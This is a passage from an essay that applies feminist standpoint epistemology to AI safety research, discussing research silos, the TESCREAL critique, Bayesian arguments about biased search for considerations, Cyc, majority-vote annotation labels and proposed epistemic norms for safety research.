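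None of this evidence shows that the researchers' backgrounds caused the pattern. Silva and Oduro collected no data on the researchers' race, sex or class. They conclude that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is, but they did not measure severity either. A direct test would compare how often teams of different composition mention social harms in safety papers on the same topic.

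Professional separation between safety and ethics researchers could also explain much of the pattern. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The separation is not complete, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Still, a safety researcher who never works with anyone who audits hiring software may not think to study discrimination, whatever their background. The separation can also leave ethics researchers poorly informed about loss of control.

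### Does it matter where a belief came from?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extend the argument from origins by tracing the goal of building artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They do so in a 2024 paper, which the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) summarises on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people building such systems, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

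Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a company pays for a study of its rival's product out of spite, the product may still be dangerous. Similarly, even if some ideas about intelligence came from eugenicists, that would not make people any less likely to lose control of an AI system. The claim that discriminatory attitudes persist is different because it concerns people working now. If true, it is a reason to check what they build and whom they hire, but supporting it requires evidence about those people beyond the history of their ideas.

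In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan finds the label "TESCREAL" useful for identifying assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Both believe that AI will shape the whole future and that there is nothing special about human minds. People who talk mainly to others who share such assumptions may stop noticing them, and an outsider can point them out. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views the label covers as if they held them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

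Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within thirty years has reason to worry whether or not future generations matter very much, while someone who thinks it won't can reasonably prioritize climate change. This seems right about extinction, and Cremer and Kemp also accept that most moral theories give reasons to prevent it.

It is less convincing about existential risk more broadly, whose definition depends on values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, humanity could live sustainably and equitably for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it had made no major technological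 progress. Many people would not rank that future alongside a nuclear war that killed everyone. A group of technology enthusiasts could easily miss how odd the ranking looks, which is the sort of error Sandra Harding warned about.

The origin of a belief also matters when other people have to rely on someone's judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp object that nobody knows how to check the accuracy of such a number. If the people making these estimates have similar backgrounds and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same figure independently. That is a reason to be less confident in the estimate, but it does not show that the true figure is lower, and the critics' low estimates also come from particular social circles.

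### Would a broader field rank the risks differently?

People who agree that the field is narrow draw opposite conclusions from this. Crawford thought that affluent white men paid too much attention to superintelligence. Casper and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who are unrepresentative and often have ties to industry, will produce evidence that emphasizes AI's benefits and understates its harms. They warn that policymakers who wait for proof may neglect some harms, including unprecedented catastrophes, and compare the situation to the Challenger space shuttle, which had flown nine times before it exploded.

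Cremer and Kemp also warn that the field's enthusiasm for technology makes it too willing to build dangerous systems. They criticise Ord for recommending research on aligned artificial general intelligence rather than delay, a moratorium or democratic control. They argue that ordinary citizens are often more cautious than their governments, citing surveys that show little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. If they are right, a more representative field might worry more about AI catastrophe and demand a halt sooner. But their picture of the field is somewhat dated. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it.

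Knowing that a group is narrow therefore does not show which way its ranking is wrong. To find that out, critics would need to compare the views of people from different backgrounds who know similar amounts about AI. Bristow and colleagues suggest that background and privilege may partly explain why safety researchers tend towards utilitarian values while ethics researchers give priority to the worst off. They trace many of the other disputes to a disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Asking whose harms should count first may well reveal differences of background, but it will not settle that disagreement.

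Many critics also assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Silva and Oduro's figures provide a rough check. As safety research expanded, the number of ethics papers per year rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Ethics research did not collapse overall, but it might have grown faster without the competition. Paper counts are also weak evidence about grants and lawmakers' time, where distraction could do more damage.

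Some effective altruists argue that anyone who calls for more members of a certain group in the movement should forecast what those members would add. They point out that variety in race or sex does not guarantee variety in ideas, and that a Black effective altruist need not know much about prison reform. Standpoint theorists would agree. But effective altruists who argue this way often take standpoint epistemology to be the expectation that people exposed to a problem know more about it than others. This leaves out the achievement thesis, which holds that exposure is only a starting point for critical work.

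Asking for a forecast is reasonable when the expected benefit is specific, such as better knowledge of how a welfare office uses software. It is too demanding when the purpose is to find blind spots, because a group cannot say in advance what it has overlooked. The group can still estimate how often newcomers have found serious errors in other fields, as the women who entered archaeology in the 1980s did, and how much harm such an error would do if nobody found it. This estimate can justify looking for people from outside the usual circles before anyone knows what they will notice.

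## Can AI safety reason, or train models, from a neutral point of view?

"Neutral" can mean that an inquiry is free of values, that everyone's interests count equally, or that a reader judges an argument without regard to who made it. Critics and defenders of AI safety often mean different things by the word, and Haraway's charge of the "god trick" applies to some of these meanings more than others.

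### Three meanings of "neutral"

Research is value-free if its results do not depend on what the researcher cares about. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that machine-learning benchmarks, the tasks and scoring rules researchers use to compare models, cannot be value-free. They start from IQ tests. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, because it both describes and praises what someone can do. Some psychologists have tried to avoid the praise by defining intelligence statistically, as the common factor, *g*, that links people's scores on different mental tasks. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide which later achievements matter enough that a good test should predict them.

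The designers of an AI safety benchmark make similar choices, such as which harms to include. Once they have chosen, the number of tests a model passes is a plain fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves accept a limited form of neutrality. The god trick charge is strongest against a developer who presents the score as a measure of safety itself and does not mention the choices behind it.

Equal moral concern is a commitment about whose interests count. An effective altruist can care as much about a stranger abroad as about a neighbour and still admit to a limited understanding of the stranger's life. The standpoint critique challenges the assumption that someone who cares about everybody equally also knows what everybody needs. It doesn't challenge the commitment to equal concern, which critics usually appeal to themselves when they complain that AI safety neglects harms to marginalised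 people.

Rationalists highly value judging an argument without regard to its author. This is a rule for weighing reasons, and whether the critique of "neutral" reasoning applies to it depends on what they think the rule achieves.

### Does it matter who makes an argument?

The rationalists' best-known defence of the rule is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 14 December 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Argument Screens Off Authority*, a later LessWrong discussion thread. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record, who each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. A listener sensibly trusts the geologist more. Then both give full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist's fame now adds very little, because it was useful only as a sign that a good argument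 probably existed.

The same pattern occurs in ordinary probability. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In Yudkowsky's model, truth gives rise to good arguments and good arguments persuade experts, so

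P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

Yudkowsky does not think this removes authority altogether. Judging a step in an argument can require intuition that comes only with decades of experience. Experts are also more likely to know of counterevidence, and a listener cannot learn what a less expert speaker missed just by hearing the evidence that speaker considered.

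Standpoint theorists begin their answer from that last concession. The equation covers how a listener should treat an argument someone has already made, but not which arguments people think of, write down and manage to publish. Standpoint theorists can accept the equation, and Tilton and Toole's advice to ask marginalised speakers for their reasons fits it well. But standpoint theorists deny that weighing the available arguments fairly is enough.

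An invented example shows how far wrong this assumption can go. Suppose that ten sound considerations bear on whether an AI system is dangerous, five on each side, all independent and equally strong. A group notices each consideration on one side with probability 0.8 and each on the other with probability 0.3, so it can expect to hold 5 × 0.8 = 4 considerations on the first side and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 on the second. If each consideration doubles the odds in favour of its side, a reader who began undecided and saw all ten would remain undecided. A group that began undecided and held a surplus of 2.5 considerations would reach odds of 2^2.5, or about 5.7 to 1, a probability of 85%. It would become this confident even if it accepted no bad arguments and didn't care who made them. The calculation is the same whether the favoured side is "dangerous" or "safe", so it applies equally to researchers who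 fear a product and a company that wants to release it.

Adding people helps only if they miss different things. If five members search independently at these rates and pool their results, they can expect to find all five considerations on the favoured side and about 4.2 on the other. Five members who all overlook the same considerations do no better than one person. Sandra Harding makes this point about research teams that share an assumption.

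A careful Bayesian would treat the list of arguments as the product of a biased search, and ask how likely the group was to end up with this list if the full set were balanced. In the example, dividing each count by the rate at which the group notices arguments on that side gives 4 / 0.8 = 5 and 1.5 / 0.3 = 5, so the group becomes undecided again. But this correction requires knowing the two rates, which the group cannot work out from its list alone. If it believed that it noticed 80% of the arguments on each side, it would estimate 5 against 1.9 and stay confident.

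To estimate the rates, the group needs outsiders to search too. Suppose they search separately and find three considerations on the neglected side, only one of which the group already had. This suggests that the group notices about a third of them. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.) The method fails if the outsiders read the same blogs as the group, because they will then tend to find the same considerations, and the group's list will look nearly complete. Without evidence of this kind, anyone could appeal to unnoticed arguments to challenge any conclusion, including the critics' own.

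Gaps like this have occurred in AI safety. Some early writers expected a fast take-off, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that high confidence in this was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because its advocates had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When others later published arguments for a slower take-off, some readers moved towards that view. The post does not claim a consensus against fast take-off. The episode supports the point about noticing, but it is not evidence that the gap had anything to do with race, sex or class.

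A listener can also learn from the fact that an informed person still disagrees. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, count this as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. The person may be mistaken, or may know something the argument left out. Asking for the person's reasons should show which is true, and Yudkowsky's rule then applies to those reasons.

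### From Cyc to majority labels

Feminist critics were questioning the neutrality of AI systems long before chatbots. In 1984 Douglas Lenat founded Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having engineers enter facts one at a time. The "expert systems" of the period covered one subject and failed absurdly outside it. A medical program, for example, might ask a man whether he was pregnant. Lenat wanted to supply the background knowledge that everybody shares, whether professor, waitress or six-year-old.

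Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, objected that there is no single body of knowledge that everybody shares. Where views conflicted, Cyc's engineers entered one as knowledge and tagged the others as beliefs. The untagged entries represented "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Although this name made the builders' point of view explicit, the system treated the entries as true by default. Adam and Furnival feared that the design would let prejudices about women or ethnic minorities pass as common sense, and that it left out the role of dissent in making knowledge. Their criticism requires only the situated knowledge thesis, and they questioned the further idea that oppression gives women a more accurate picture of the world.

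*Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) retells an example from Alison Adam's 1998 book. Cyc's engineers recorded as knowledge that an American driver is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Adam replied that this may also depend on the driver's race, age and gender, and on the car. It is a good example because police records could show whether she was right, and the engineers could then correct the entry.

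Most AI systems now learn statistical patterns from data, and no engineer approves each fact. Keyes and Creel argue that the criticism still applies, because the data come from places such as Wikipedia and Flickr, which record what some people know and leave out much of what others know. Developers also train models more directly on people's judgements, paying annotators to mark posts as hateful or harmless, or to say which of two chatbot answers is better. When annotators disagree, developers commonly take the majority view or an average.

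Suppose that 100 annotators judge a post about a minority group to which 10 of them belong. (The numbers are invented.)

| Annotators | Number | Flag the post | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the targeted group | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 27% |

Since only 27% flag the post, it enters the training data as harmless, and the label does not show that the two groups disagreed. A model trained on many such labels will learn to treat similar posts as harmless. At these rates, members of the group would have to make up about 43% of the annotators before a majority flagged the post, so recruiting a few more would not change the label. A panel of three picked at random from the 100 annotators would have a 73% chance of including no one from the group.

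The table does not show who is right. The group's members may recognise a coded insult that other people miss, or they may be misreading a clumsy joke. To find out, a researcher could ask both sides for their reasons, look at how people use the phrase elsewhere, and mix in posts whose meaning is well established. The group's 90% is strong evidence if its members rarely flag the harmless posts, but weak evidence if they flag most of them. Even then, people may agree on what a post means and whom it hurts but disagree about whether a website should remove it. Neither a majority nor a minority of annotators can settle that by knowing more, because it is a question of values.

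Minority groups do not always see more harm than the majority does. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research on models that failed to classify homophobic posts as hate speech, but also on models that too often marked African American English as toxic. People who know that dialect would have flagged less of it.

### Belonging to a group and holding a standpoint

Fazelpour and Fleisher call the general problem perspectival homogenization, the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement while an AI system is being built. Majority voting is one cause, but developers can also suppress disagreement earlier, by consulting too few kinds of people, or later, by publishing a dataset without recording the disputes. The problem can arise within a single system, so it differs from the worry that many companies will use similar models and all make the same mistakes. Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers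 to check for it at each stage rather than wait for bad results, partly because the team that collects the labels often can't control how other teams use them.

They also reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only for subjective questions. In one of their examples, only one evaluator knows of other datasets that someone could combine with a model's answer, so only she sees that the answer threatens a person's privacy. If everyone works alone and the majority decides, her correct judgement looks like an error. The example requires only that people know different things, and the evaluator need not be marginalised.

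Where social position does matter, Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the achievement thesis. An annotator from a targeted group may never have thought much about hate speech or discussed it with others, and so may have no standpoint on it. A company that fills a quota with such annotators can miss the standpoint it was looking for and wrongly believe it has solved the problem. They recommend working with experts from the community, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have a relevant standpoint.

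This follows the theory more closely than a quota does, but it makes selection harder. Leaders of advocacy groups may be as unrepresentative as the seminar guests Táíwò worries about, and a company could choose the organisations that suit it. Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a framework for these decisions but no experiment. The obvious experiment would compare annotators chosen for their expertise with others from the same group, using posts whose meaning researchers had established independently.

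### Asking annotators to reflect

Another approach is to ask annotators how their own position affects their judgement. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 30 workers from the online platform Prolific. The workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one seeking a secretary and one for a skincare product. After that, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained the connection. Five later gave hour-long interviews.

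Some workers drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman attributed her view of the job advertisement to her gender and her view of the skincare advertisement to her ethnicity. A fixed demographic label on all her answers would not have shown this. Others noticed limits to what they knew. One white man wrote that he sometimes found it difficult to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. The clearest change came from a woman who had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but, on reflection, pointed out that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly.

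The exercise also had drawbacks. One man found it emotional to recall his childhood, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another worker worried about who would see her data. Some workers wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision to hold back, though haste or confusion could produce the same answers. The task took 32 minutes on average at £9 an hour, or about £4.80 per person for two texts. Developers who need many thousands of labels could afford this only for a few difficult cases.

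The study achieved its purpose of showing what such reflection can look like. It cannot show that reflection produces better labels, because it had no comparison group that rated the same texts without reflecting and no independent measure of which ratings were right. Arzberger and colleagues had also filled the texts with cues about fairness and asked the workers directly how their identity shaped their reading, so the connection many of them found is unsurprising. The woman who reconsidered the job advertisement might have spotted the same problem if someone had just told her to reread it. A larger study could test this by randomly assigning some annotators to reflect on their identity and others to spend the same time rereading.

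### Which remedies would help?

Wider participation can bring in considerations that a narrow group misses, if the newcomers can affect the result. Keyes and Creel warn that it can also backfire. After critics showed that facial recognition worked less well for some groups, companies used the criticism to justify collecting images of more diverse faces, which extended surveillance to more people. Some people may reasonably prefer to stay out of the data. Keyes and Creel suggest federated learning as a partial solution, in which many parties train a model together without handing their data to one central owner.

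Recording disagreement is the most direct remedy for the problem with majority labels. A dataset that kept both the 90% and the 20% would let developers train a model to predict how different people will react, and postpone the choice between those reactions until someone uses the model. Fazelpour and Fleisher would also record annotators' reasons, so that users could tell an informed objection from a careless one. Somebody must still decide whether the website shows the post, but they can now see whom they are overruling. The main drawback is privacy, because combined details about an annotator's background can identify them.

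Researchers can also state their own social position, as some AI conferences encourage. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes workshops that applied Haraway's idea of situated knowledge by asking designers which communities they felt accountable to. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) uses standpoint theory to analyse its authors' own experience as early-career AI researchers, based on 16 hours of recorded discussion. In one episode, a data science assignment on insurance risk required students to delete unusual medical records to improve the model. The authors realised that the deleted records belonged to people like them. The assignment included a discussion question about the effect on those people, but its next steps still used the reduced data.

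This is a good example of someone noticing a choice that others treated as routine. It does not show how common such choices are or whether deleting the records made the model less accurate for anyone, and Raman and colleagues say they are not offering a general theory. They also cite studies which found that formal statements of position are often poorly connected to the research they accompany. Readers learn little from a list of an author's identities unless the author also explains which decision they affected. Readers can make more use of a disclosure that a company paid for the study or gave its authors access to a model that nobody else can test.

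Open checking does not depend on researchers' understanding of themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for safety research. Under these principles, researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures, keep a register of what they do not know, and have an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. Navaie draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, summarised as "method over authority", which is close to Yudkowsky's rule. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such checks is 28%.

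These checks would help people outside the right social circle challenge a claim, and Navaie recommends them partly to reduce the risk of an intellectual monoculture. They work best on claims already made. An independent team may well discover that a test for deception does not work, but it is less likely to notice that nobody tested how the model treats people who write in African American English. Navaie's principles also include audits by other disciplines and rewards for finding flaws, which would widen the search if the organisers recruited from outside the field.

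Navaie calls the code a proposal, not a validated intervention, and acknowledges that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on burdens its competitors avoid. One suggested answer is for funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Some of that money could pay people from outside the field to list what the claims leave out, before they see the field's own list.
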